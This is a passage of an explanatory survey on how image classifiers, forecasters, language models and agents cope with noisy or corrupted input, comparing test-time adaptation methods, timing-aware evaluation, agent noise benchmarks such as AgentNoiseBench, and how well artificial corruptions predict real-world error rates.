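| CoTTA | 82.2% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 54.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 36.0% |
| SoTTA | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 80.0% |

With pure noise, three of the four existing methods in the table lost their advantage over the frozen model and scored a few points below it, while EATA fell much further. Much of the drop comes from the batch statistics. When half a batch is noise, its mean and variance match neither the noise nor the photographs, and this alone lowered accuracy by 24 points. The training step also adapts the model to the noise. As the model fitted the noise pictures, their influence on the parameters shrank quickly and accuracy on the real photographs fell.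 EATA's low score is surprising, since its entropy filter should reject pictures the model is unsure about.

The SoTTA method has two defences. It trains on a memory of 64 pictures, keeping only those it classifies with confidence and balancing the predicted classes, because noise pictures tend to get low confidence and to fall into a few classes. It also looks for parameters at which prediction entropy stays low after a small change to them, much as SAR does, so that any noise picture that gets into the memory has less effect.

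Used alone, the confidence filter reduced accuracy to 34.9% on the stream with nothing added. Under pure noise, the search for stable parameters reached 60.5% accuracy alone, 68.7% with the confidence filter, 77.7% with class balancing and 80.0% with both.

SoTTA's confidence threshold was 0.99 for CIFAR-10-C but 0.33 for ImageNet-C, and the owner of a new camera would have to set it without labels. SoTTA was also less effective when the irrelevant pictures resembled the ones it was meant to classify. On ImageNet-C, photographs of other objects lowered its accuracy from 39.8% to 27.9%, while pure noise lowered it only to 39.0%. Cows and hikers look much more like coyotes than random pixels do, so a camera trap's owner should not rely on the smaller loss.

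In later work, the system must also reject the unfamiliar pictures. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, used streams in which both known and unknown objects were corrupted. Their method, TALOR, does not change the network's parameters. A classifier's last layer amplifies some combinations of features and gives others almost no weight. TALOR uses the low-weight combinations to estimate how far the corruption has shifted the amplified ones, and subtracts the estimate before the last layer. On ImageNet-C it beat the next-best method by 2.2 points on a combined score for naming known objects and rejecting unknown ones, and ran 2.5 times faster.

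### An alarm that learns from the same data

Another safeguard is to let the model adapt and have a monitor raise an alarm when something goes wrong. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on forecasting, where the true values arrive with time, so nobody has to label anything. It used three frozen forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) and five public streams: two from electricity transformers, and one each for weather, electricity use and traffic. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps. An adapter learned to correct the forecasts as the true values came in, and a monitor tracked the same errors the adapter learned from.

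The monitor checks whether the errors are getting worse by simulating a series of bets that they are. The simulated wealth starts at 1. For each new error, the monitor computes p, roughly the share of earlier errors that were at least as large, and multiplies the wealth by a factor such as 1/(2√p). If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. An error with p = 0.04 multiplies the wealth by 2.5, so four in a row raise it from 1 to 39, past the alarm threshold of 20. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 by luck to 1/20, however long the stream. This limit holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

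Overlapping forecasts break this premise. If each forecast covers 96 hours and a new one is made every hour, consecutive forecasts share 95 target hours. One unusual hour therefore enters 96 consecutive errors, and the monitor repeatedly counts the same surprise as new evidence. Han and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation with no change and no adaptation. When every forecast's targets had fresh random noise, the alarm went off in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with the theorem's limit of 3. With overlapping targets, it went off in 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this simple case.

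On the real streams, each of the 135 runs with uncorrupted feedback produced at least one false alarm. The frozen models' errors also set off the textbook version of the monitor, so the problem can occur without adaptation. A similar monitor for a camera would probably raise false alarms too, because consecutive frames of one animal produce similar scores.

False alarms did damage because, after each alarm, the system reset the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty and made the adapter learn faster. On the weather stream, a disturbance lasting three time steps then made the errors grow out of control for two of the three forecasting models. Across 450 runs in which the adapter received its feedback immediately, the full response led to 60 such failures, compared with one when the reset was left out.

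The researchers also corrupted 1%, 5% or 10% of the feedback with spikes, shifted levels or frozen values. When 5% of the feedback had spikes and feedback arrived only once the true values were known, the adapter failed or became less accurate in all 45 runs without protection and in 40 with the monitor. A plain cutoff that clipped or skipped extreme errors reduced the number to 18, but it helped little against lasting faults. When 5% of the feedback froze, the error with the cutoff rose to between 2.7 and 14.8 times its normal level on four of the streams.

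A monitor that watches an adapting model can also miss a real change, because the model adapts to the change before the alarm goes off. After a lasting shift, a second kind of detector raised the alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when applied to the frozen model's errors, but in none when applied to the adapter's errors. Running the frozen model alongside the adapted one therefore gives a clearer signal, though the dependence between errors still undermines any formal guarantee.

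The comparison would also have shown that this adapter wasn't worth using. With feedback that a real system could have had, its forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 combinations of model, stream and feedback rule. Another published adapter improved the forecasts on every stream except weather, so the poor result is specific to this adapter rather than true of forecasting in general.

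### Answers that arrive too late

Tent takes about two and a half times as long per batch as the frozen model, which costs it nothing in the conventional test. Alfarra and colleagues instead released batches at the speed of the frozen model. If a method runs at speed R and the stream at speed r, the method adapts only to every C-th batch, with

C = ⌈r / R⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The most recently adapted version of the model answers for the batches in between. C was 1 for recomputed statistics, 3 for Tent and 54 for MEMO. For DDA, which cleans each picture with an image generator, it was 810. An ImageNet-C corruption fills about 780 batches, so DDA would adapt to a single one.

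This put SHOT, a simpler method from 2020, ahead of SAR and Tent. SHOT's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 40.9%, while SAR's fell from 43.8% to 36.6% and Tent's from 42.7% to 38.4%.

Sreeram and colleagues found the protocol too lenient because it ignores the resources needed to run a second copy of the model on the remaining batches, which a small device may not have. They also found it too harsh on small delays because of its rounding. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that needs 101 milliseconds per batch misses as many batches as one that needs 200. Their framework, Tempora, measures time in milliseconds, uses a single copy of the model, and scores each method in three ways.

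**Deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals. The system holds the newest one while it works, and loses any that a newer one replaces. If α is the share of batches it serves, then

U = α · (accuracy on the batches served)

The frozen model serves every batch, so a method that serves only a fraction α of them beats it only if its accuracy on those batches exceeds a₀/α, where a₀ is the frozen model's accuracy. If 1,000 pictures arrive and the frozen model gets 18% right, or 180, a method that serves only 500 must get more than 180 of those right, which is over 36%. At the fastest rate the frozen model can handle, one batch every 39.9 milliseconds, Tent served 41.2% of the batches. Its accuracy on them was 40.3%, below the 44.2% it needed to match the frozen model.

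**Delay.** In this setting a user sends the next batch as soon as the last answer arrives. Nothing is lost, but late answers are worth less. The system multiplies each batch's accuracy by

κ = 1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

where d is the delay beyond the frozen model's normal time λ, and T is the total waiting time at which an answer loses half its value. With λ = 39.9 and T = 50 milliseconds, Tent's delay of about 57 milliseconds gives κ = 0.15, so its accuracy of 42.9% is worth 6.5%. With T = 1,000, κ would be 0.94 and adaptation would cost almost nothing.

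**Budget.** A drone may have a fixed amount of battery for adaptation and no deadline for individual answers. The method adapts until it has used up its extra computing time, and then the model stays as it is. If β is the share of batches processed by then,

U = β · (accuracy while adapting) + (1 − β) · (accuracy afterwards)

The table gives results on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with the strictest setting of each measure. AdaBN is another name for recomputed statistics, NEO adjusts the network's features without training, and CMF is a later method related to ROID.

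| Method | Time per batch | No time limit | Deadline (39.9 ms) | Delay (T = 50 ms) | Budget (1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 ms | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 ms | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
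| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The near-zero scores in the last column result from how adaptation stops. One second of extra computing is enough for about 17 batches of Tent. When adaptation ends, the model switches from each batch's own statistics to a running average, which is still badly wrong after so few batches. Accuracy then drops to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. SHOT-IM avoids this drop because it keeps the statistics from the original training. Restoring those statistics at the switch would probably prevent the failure, so the scores reflect careless stopping more than the value of a short adaptation.

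Sreeram and colleagues compared the methods on 15 corruptions under 16 time limits, making 240 comparisons. CMF had the highest accuracy on 10 of the 15 corruptions when there was no limit. Under the limits, it did not come first in 211 of the 240 comparisons, and it did worse than the frozen model in 79. ETA never came first without a limit but did in 103 of the 240 comparisons, mostly under moderate limits. With a vision transformer, NEO came first most often.

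The ordinary ranking is still useful when there is time to spare. Its average correlation with the timed ranking was −0.19 at the fastest rate and 0.97 when batches arrived a quarter as often. A biologist who collects a memory card once a month and processes the pictures overnight can largely ignore these results, but a shop that analyses live video can't. The researchers estimated that their graphics processor could handle 53 cameras at 30 frames a second with a frozen model, or 13 if the model had enough time to adapt.

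Tempora keeps the other conditions of the conventional test: the pictures are shuffled and the model is reset for each corruption. LAME did worse than the frozen model in all 240 comparisons, although it had been the best of the earlier methods on Gong and colleagues' ordered stream. Tempora also starts timing only when a full batch of 64 pictures is ready. A single camera at 30 frames a second takes 2.1 seconds to fill a batch, far longer than any deadline tested.

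## Noise in the input of language models and agents

A language model reads text and writes a reply. An agent is a language model that also calls tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, reads what they return and decides what to do next. Both receive noisy input from users, who mistype and contradict themselves. Agents also receive it from tools that fail or return wrong data.

Noise is harder to define for text than for images because a small typo can turn one valid request into another. If a biologist means to tell an agent, "Delete the pictures from camera 12 that show no animal," but types 21 instead of 12, the agent deletes pictures from the wrong camera.

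### Where harmless noise ends

| Kind of noise | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | "Delete teh pictures from camera 12 that show no animal." | Unchanged |
| Changed wording | "Erase every image from camera 12 without an animal in it." | Unchanged |
| Irrelevant context | The original request, plus "My sister gave me camera 12." | Unchanged |
| Missing content | "Delete the pictures from camera that show no animal." | Ask which camera |
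| False content | A tool reports that a picture of a fox is empty | Check the report if anything contradicts it |

Only the first three kinds can leave the right response unchanged, and even they sometimes change it. Extra line breaks don't matter in the biologist's sentence, but in the programming language Python, a line's indentation can determine whether it runs once or a hundred times. "Remove the pictures" might mean moving them off the memory card rather than deleting them. The seemingly irrelevant remark "Cameras 12 and 14 swapped places in May" matters if the biologist is really thinking of a location.

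The limit is different for false content. If nothing available to the agent contradicts the tool's report about the fox, the agent can't know that the report is wrong. A test on such a case measures the damage to the input rather than the agent's skill, as does a test with fog too thick to see through.

### Changed wording and changed layout

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), first titled *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, compared two groups of changes to questions. The first group changed a question's wording, by paraphrasing it or replacing words with synonyms. The second changed its presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the format or inserting an irrelevant sentence. A language model checked that the reworded questions still had the same answer, and a program checked that the others kept every number, unit and question word.

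The effect of each change was measured by how often the model's final answer differed from its answer to the original question. If rewording the questions changes 30% of the answers and presenting them differently changes 10%, the gap is 20 percentage points. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a wrong answer that becomes right also counts as a change.

One study tested ten models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require facts from several documents. Most were small open models from 2023 and 2024, but some were newer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the two groups of changes were matched by the number of characters changed, rewording was more disruptive than the other kind of change by an average of 19.69 points. It was more disruptive in 64 of 68 combinations of model, test and prompting method.

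That average depends heavily on the Qwen models. Without them, the gap was 11.10 points over 48 combinations, which implies a gap of about 40 points for the 20 Qwen combinations. A small Qwen model had also written the paraphrases and synonyms.

Results were much weaker in the follow-up, which tested Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model kept out of the main experiment. Zhang and Guo had predicted a clear gap when a capable model works on manageable tasks, but the gap averaged only 1.08 points across the four such combinations. They report a significant result after pooling these with 12 earlier combinations, whose gap averaged 13.0 points, so nearly all of the effect comes from the older data. A second judging model's verdicts on which answers had changed also agreed only moderately with the first's (κ = 0.50, on the scale used earlier for error consistency). The study gives some evidence that small,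 older models are sensitive to rewording, but little reason to expect a gap of 20 points in current ones.

### Irrelevant text and the 80% figure

Inserting a sentence was one of the milder changes in *AgentDiff*, but the sentence was short and openly irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduced NoisyBench, which adds far more text. Its 11 datasets cover reasoning, tool use, alignment (here including social bias) and answering questions from documents. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Each version has 2,766 examples left after filtering out distractors that might help.

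The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports losses of up to 80% for "state-of-the-art models", but that figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model from early 2025. With hard negatives, its average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3, a relative loss of 80.6%.

The size of that loss also depends on the kind of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for n scores is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

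A single score near zero makes this mean very small. The model's score on one dataset, customer service for a shop, fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which produced most of the drop. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. The last column of the table shows this calculation for all seven models, which date from 2025.

| Model | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative | Hard negative, ordinary average |
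|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

Losses of 20% to 45% are still large when a careful reader could ignore the added text. A distractor's similarity to the question seems to matter more than its length. As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning, while longer distractors did not make the reasoning longer.

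Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to undermine a model's alignment, but the results of their main example, a test of social bias, support a much milder claim. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%.

### Missing and false instructions

*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a clear goal and a guide to reaching it, then damaged the guide. In one game, the agent had to build a weapon and defeat an enemy. The researchers first made sure a solution existed, so an agent that noticed the problem could still win by exploring.

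GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, won 70% of games with a correct guide, 52% with a vague one and 48% with one that left out information. With a guide that gave a false recipe for the weapon, it won 12%, less than the 16% it won without a guide. Letting it try up to three times and reflect on its failures did not raise this win rate. People won 44% of games with the false recipe, though only five took part.

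Missing information did far less damage in a cooking task, where the same model succeeded 98% of the time with the full guide and 96% when the guide didn't say where to find the ingredients. The agent could look for the ingredients itself, so a gap in the instructions does less harm when the agent can easily fill it.

### AgentNoiseBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentNoiseBench*, the broadest of these tests for agents. They looked for common problems in logs of real conversations between users and agents, and sorted the problems into two groups.

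| User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Failed calls |
| Contradictory instructions | Incomplete responses |
| Redundant information | Wrong facts |
| Drifting from the topic | Misleading content |
| Probing the limits of the agent's knowledge | Redundant information |

A language model, the noise generator, rewrites the messages that the agent would otherwise have received. The researchers kept its parameters fixed and searched for the instructions θ that do the most harm:

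θ* = argmax_θ L( A, G(x; θ) ), subject to G(x; θ) being solvable

Here x is the original message, G(x; θ) is the noisy version, A is a strong reference agent such as OpenAI's o3, and L measures how much A's performance drops. The constraint rules out noise that removes something the task requires. For example, a booking tool can fail once and then work, but it can't fail every time, because that would make the task unsolvable. After the search, every agent faces noise from the same generator with the same instructions.

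Noise produced this way falls between ordinary corruption and adversarial perturbation. Its types come from real use, but the procedure searches for wording that makes a strong agent fail. The resulting losses are therefore probably larger than naturally occurring noise of the same types would cause.

*AgentNoiseBench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the noise to three sets of tasks. τ²-Bench covers customer service in shops, airlines and telecoms, VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services and travel, and the search tasks are questions that require several documents to answer. The search tasks involve no conversation, so they have only tool noise. A run counts as successful only if the outcome is right and every step is valid, so a measured drop in the success rate can include runs that reached the right outcome through an invalid step.

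Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, some both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). The newest was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table gives success rates for six of the models, and the last row is the plain average over all 25 results.

| Model | τ²: clean | τ²: tool noise | τ²: user noise | Vita: clean | Vita: tool noise | Vita: user noise | Search: clean | Search: tool noise |
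|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81% | 61% | 72% | 53% | 45% | 45% | 49% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 56% | 78% | 47% | 34% | 40% | 49% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 73% | 57% | 65% | 51% | 41% | 41% | 35% | 29% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% | 50% | 46% | 44% | 46% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 60% | 37% | 55% | 49% | 34% | 38% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 33% | 29% | 27% |
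| All results | 64% | 42% | 56% | 41% | 32% | 33% | 36% | 29% |

Wang and colleagues report that noise lowered scores by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean score. The average loss was 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-Bench and 16.8% on the search tasks. Noise also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3-Max was the best model on clean τ²-Bench tasks, but GPT-5.2 overtook it under tool noise.

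The paper concludes that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, because a model can often infer what a confused user meant but not what a failed tool would have returned. The difference is large on τ²-Bench, but the two kinds of noise do almost equal damage on VitaBench, so the conclusion depends on the task. Contradictions did the most harm among user problems, and ambiguity did relatively little. Failed calls were the worst tool problem, while incomplete and redundant responses were milder.

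The published scores fit less well with another conclusion, that reasoning gives little protection against noise. Under tool noise on τ²-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 32% of its clean score without thinking and 22% with it. Five of the seven models tested in both modes lost a smaller share with thinking, but on the search tasks the thinking models as a group lost more.

Few tests cover later models. *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026) had agents choose which measurements to take when the results contained random error. On a simulated grid, all five models scored below a comparison run. The newest, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 7.67 against 7.87. On a task based on a protein whose amino acids had scrambled names, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.36 against 4.67 for the comparison run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 scored about 1. These scores don't compare performance on clean and noisy input, so they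 can't show whether the 20.8% loss has shrunk.

### How one bad result spreads

A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture. An agent's mistake can, because its actions partly determine what it reads next.

Suppose the biologist asks an agent to arrange a visit to the camera with the weakest battery:

1. The battery tool should list 40 cameras, but its response breaks off after camera 20.
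2. The agent picks camera 7, the weakest on the list.
3. It books a permit for the valley where camera 7 stands.
4. The permit office confirms the booking.

Camera 31, which had the weakest battery, stops working before anyone visits it. Everything after step 1 is accurate, including the confirmation in step 4, so checking the later steps one at a time would reveal nothing. The only warning was that the list had 20 entries instead of 40.

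A simple model shows how the risk grows with the length of a task. If each tool result is faulty with probability q, the agent notices a fault with probability r, and any unnoticed fault ruins the task, the chance of success over n calls is

(1 − q(1 − r))^n

With q = 5% and r = 50%, an agent succeeds 88% of the time when a task needs 5 calls and 60% when it needs 20. The formula assumes that faults are independent. It underestimates success on tasks in which some results don't matter.

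Wang and colleagues found that noise usually did the most harm in the middle of a task. They suggest that at this stage an agent acts on what it has gathered and mistakes a bad result for a reliable one, whereas it is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end. They also measured the agents' uncertainty, as the entropy of their outputs, over 50 runs in each of three conditions. In clean runs, uncertainty fell as the task went on. User noise raised it at the start, and tool noise kept it relatively high from the middle onwards. This is a correlation, as they note, and doesn't prove that the uncertainty caused the failures.

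In 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B, Zhang and Guo found that rewording a question left the model's first action unchanged but gradually changed its reasoning from the second step on. Rewording affected only about 0.17 more steps than changes of presentation did. Self-correction was rare after both kinds of change, at 2.4% and 2.0%.

Tools can also bring more noise into a task. Lee and colleagues found that tools such as document search and a calculator improved their models' performance on clean questions but lowered it when distractors were present. They think the agents treated the distractors as evidence and then searched for more material based on them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, likewise found that tool use doesn't necessarily beat plain step-by-step reasoning when the input contains distractors related to the question.

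### Training agents on noise

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents in noisy surroundings with a method called NoisyAgent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, and up to half of them contain user or tool noise. When the success rate with noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without it, the training program makes the noise harder and more frequent. The program compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so that an attempt isn't rated lower just because noise made it harder.

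The researchers trained two open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them on τ²-Bench and VitaBench with and without AgentNoiseBench's noise. The table shows success rates averaged over the six areas these tests cover. The ordinary training used GSPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
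| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Most of the improvement over the original models came from ordinary training, but adding noise to the training raised scores by a further four to five points on noisy tasks and one to two on clean ones. This gain depended on mixing clean and noisy attempts. On delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5% with the full method, 16.0% when trained without noise and 13.3% when every training attempt was noisy.

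These results don't show whether the gains extend to unfamiliar noise. The training included ambiguous, contradictory and redundant user messages, and failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant tool results, all of which also appear in AgentNoiseBench. Topic drift and probing questions appear only in the test, but the published scores combine all the noise types, so readers can't tell whether the agents improved on those two. Several researchers helped design both the training noise and the test.

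Image classifiers trained by Geirhos and colleagues did very badly on a type of noise missing from their training, so agents may also struggle with noise they haven't seen. One could test this directly by leaving failed tool calls, for example, out of an agent's training and then measuring its success when calls fail. The agents' improvement on clean tasks suggests that they learned something generally useful, but it doesn't show how well they would handle unfamiliar noise.

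Other training methods can lower a model's score. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate worked examples that included distractors, and its average score on NoisyBench's hard negatives fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised the average to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. The training material again contained the same three kinds of distractor as the test, though in different texts.

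### Questions about damaged pictures

Many language models also accept pictures, and these vision-language models can be tested with familiar image corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in two multiple-choice tests. Of these changes, 42 had low, middle and high severities, and the other seven were either on or off. The study tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2025 and early 2026. Its main results cover nine of these models and leave out two versions with extended reasoning.

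Changes that disturb shapes and positions lowered scores the most. On MMBench, a test that depends strongly on the picture, resizing artefacts and elastic distortion caused the largest drops, up to 34 percentage points. Most mild changes lowered a model's score by at most one point.

Some questions can be answered without looking at the picture, so a small loss may only mean that the picture hardly mattered. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues divided each loss by the picture's contribution:

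relative loss = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with no picture)

Including the picture raised scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. A five-point drop therefore removes about 11% of that gain on MMBench and 42% on MMMU-Pro.

Turning pictures upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of this drop may not reflect a weakness in the models, because either change can alter the right answer to a question and so is not a valid corruption for that question. Inverting the colours can do this when a question asks for the colour of a car, and a flip can do it when a question asks about left and right.

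More severe corruption did more damage on average, but individual corruptions often did not follow this pattern. The mean relative loss on MMBench rose from 1.6% at low severity to 9.7% at high severity. Yet low-severity glass blur lowered the score by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. This difference partly reflects how the researchers set the severity levels for each corruption. The results for glass blur alone are more surprising, because it did the most harm at low severity, less at middle severity, and the least at high severity.

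Sui and colleagues also examined severity with Bench-C, their set of corruption-sensitive questions. Across 19 corruptions and 13 open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, blur did the most damage, perhaps because the models need fine outlines and small print. As severity increased, the models' confidence matched correctness less well on questions they had originally answered correctly, and somewhat better on those they had got wrong. Sui and colleagues interpret the improvement as instability, since a strong corruption can accidentally push a wrong answer towards the right one.

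Noise can raise an agent's score. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (May 2026), a language model had to open a simulated mechanical puzzle using a description of its joints' positions. With accurate descriptions, the model succeeded 23.3% of the time. When the software had a 40% chance of reporting each joint's state wrongly, the success rate was about 2.85 times as high, and it fell again at higher noise levels. The false reports may have led the model to try moves it would otherwise have skipped. A higher score under noise is therefore not evidence that the model reasoned better or recognised the false reports.

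## Whether artificial corruption predicts real conditions

A biologist who has tested several classifiers on artificial fog may want to predict three things about real fog: how often a classifier will be wrong, which classifier will do best, and which pictures it will get wrong. A test can predict one of these well and another badly. If real fog raises every classifier's error rate by 15 points more than artificial fog does, the test underestimates the error rates but still ranks the classifiers correctly. A classifier can also get 30% of pictures wrong in both kinds of fog but fail on different pictures in each.

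### Effective robustness and the 2020 comparison

Early research on robustness relied mostly on artificially altered pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to check whether robustness to such pictures carried over to unaltered photographs from new sources.

Like relative mCE, their measure separates robustness from general accuracy, but it does so by comparing each model with ordinary models that are equally accurate on the usual test. Taori and colleagues defined a model's effective robustness as

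ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the usual test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would reach on the new test. They estimated β from 78 models trained without any special measures for robustness. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the usual test score 70% on the new one, and those that score 90% score 78%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points, and one that falls from 90% to 76% has −2.

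One of the new tests was ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's test set. Accuracy on the original test predicted ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and the correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05. Training on much more data was the main measure that helped, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy instead of the 8.6 predicted by the trend.

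These new tests contained different photographs, objects in unfamiliar scenes and frames from videos, but they did not focus on bad weather or faulty cameras. The weak correlation is good evidence that a corruption score doesn't measure robustness in general, but much weaker evidence about whether artificial fog predicts performance in real fog. The study also provides a baseline for later comparisons, because a corruption test is useful for choosing a model only if it predicts real performance better than clean accuracy does.

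### The real error rate

Speech researchers have compared real and simulated noise directly in the CHiME challenges, which are public competitions in recognising speech in noisy places. For the third challenge, according to *On the Relevance of Auditory-Based Gabor Features for Deep Learning* (2017), 12 Americans read newspaper sentences to a tablet with six microphones. They read in a quiet booth, in a café, on public transport, in a pedestrian area and at a street junction. According to *Speaker-Invariant Training via Adversarial Learning* (2018), the organisers made the simulated versions by taking clean speech, adding the estimated acoustics of each place, and mixing in noise recorded there separately.

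*Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) reports word error rates on both kinds of recording. The table shows three of its systems, which differ in how they turn sound into numbers and whether they first try to remove echoes.

| System | Development, real | Development, simulated | Final test, real | Final test, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard features | 7.8% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
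| Envelope features | 7.0% | 8.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Standard features with an earlier echo-removal method | 7.7% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 13.3% |

On the development data, the standard system's error rate was almost exactly the same for simulated speech as for real speech. On the final test, the same system made 44% more errors on real speech than on simulated speech. An engineer who had checked the simulation only against the development data would have trusted it too much.

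A more careful simulation predicted real error rates more closely. For *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), four people read 272 sentences from various positions in an apartment and then read the same sentences in a studio. The researchers measured how sound travelled from each position to the microphones and applied the measurements to the studio recordings. With a single distant microphone, the better of two recognisers had an error rate of 39.8% on the real recordings and 41.1% on the simulated ones. The simulated rate was 1.0 to 2.5 points higher for both recognisers and all three ways of using the microphones. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) attributes part of the difference to the speakers, who inevitably said the same sentence differently the second time.

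That accuracy required using the same speakers and sentences and taking measurements in the same apartment, which is nearly as much work as recording the speech there. The main problem in the apartment was echo, which a measurement of the room captures well. Street noise is harder to capture this way because it changes from moment to moment.

An image model's error rate in real conditions depends heavily on the camera's settings. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

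ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. On photographs of those pictures shown on a screen, it scored 32.2% with automatic exposure, an average of 50.2% across the manual settings, and 80.1% with the best manual setting. No single artificial test could have predicted all three scores. The lower scores may not be typical of cameras outdoors, because some manual settings were extreme enough to ruin the picture and automatic exposure has difficulty with a bright screen in a dark room.

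A screen also produces its own light, while most objects only reflect it. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore photographed printed pictures under six lighting conditions to create ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs. Prints respond to room lighting more like real objects do, but they are flat, so neither dataset shows how light falls on a three-dimensional animal.

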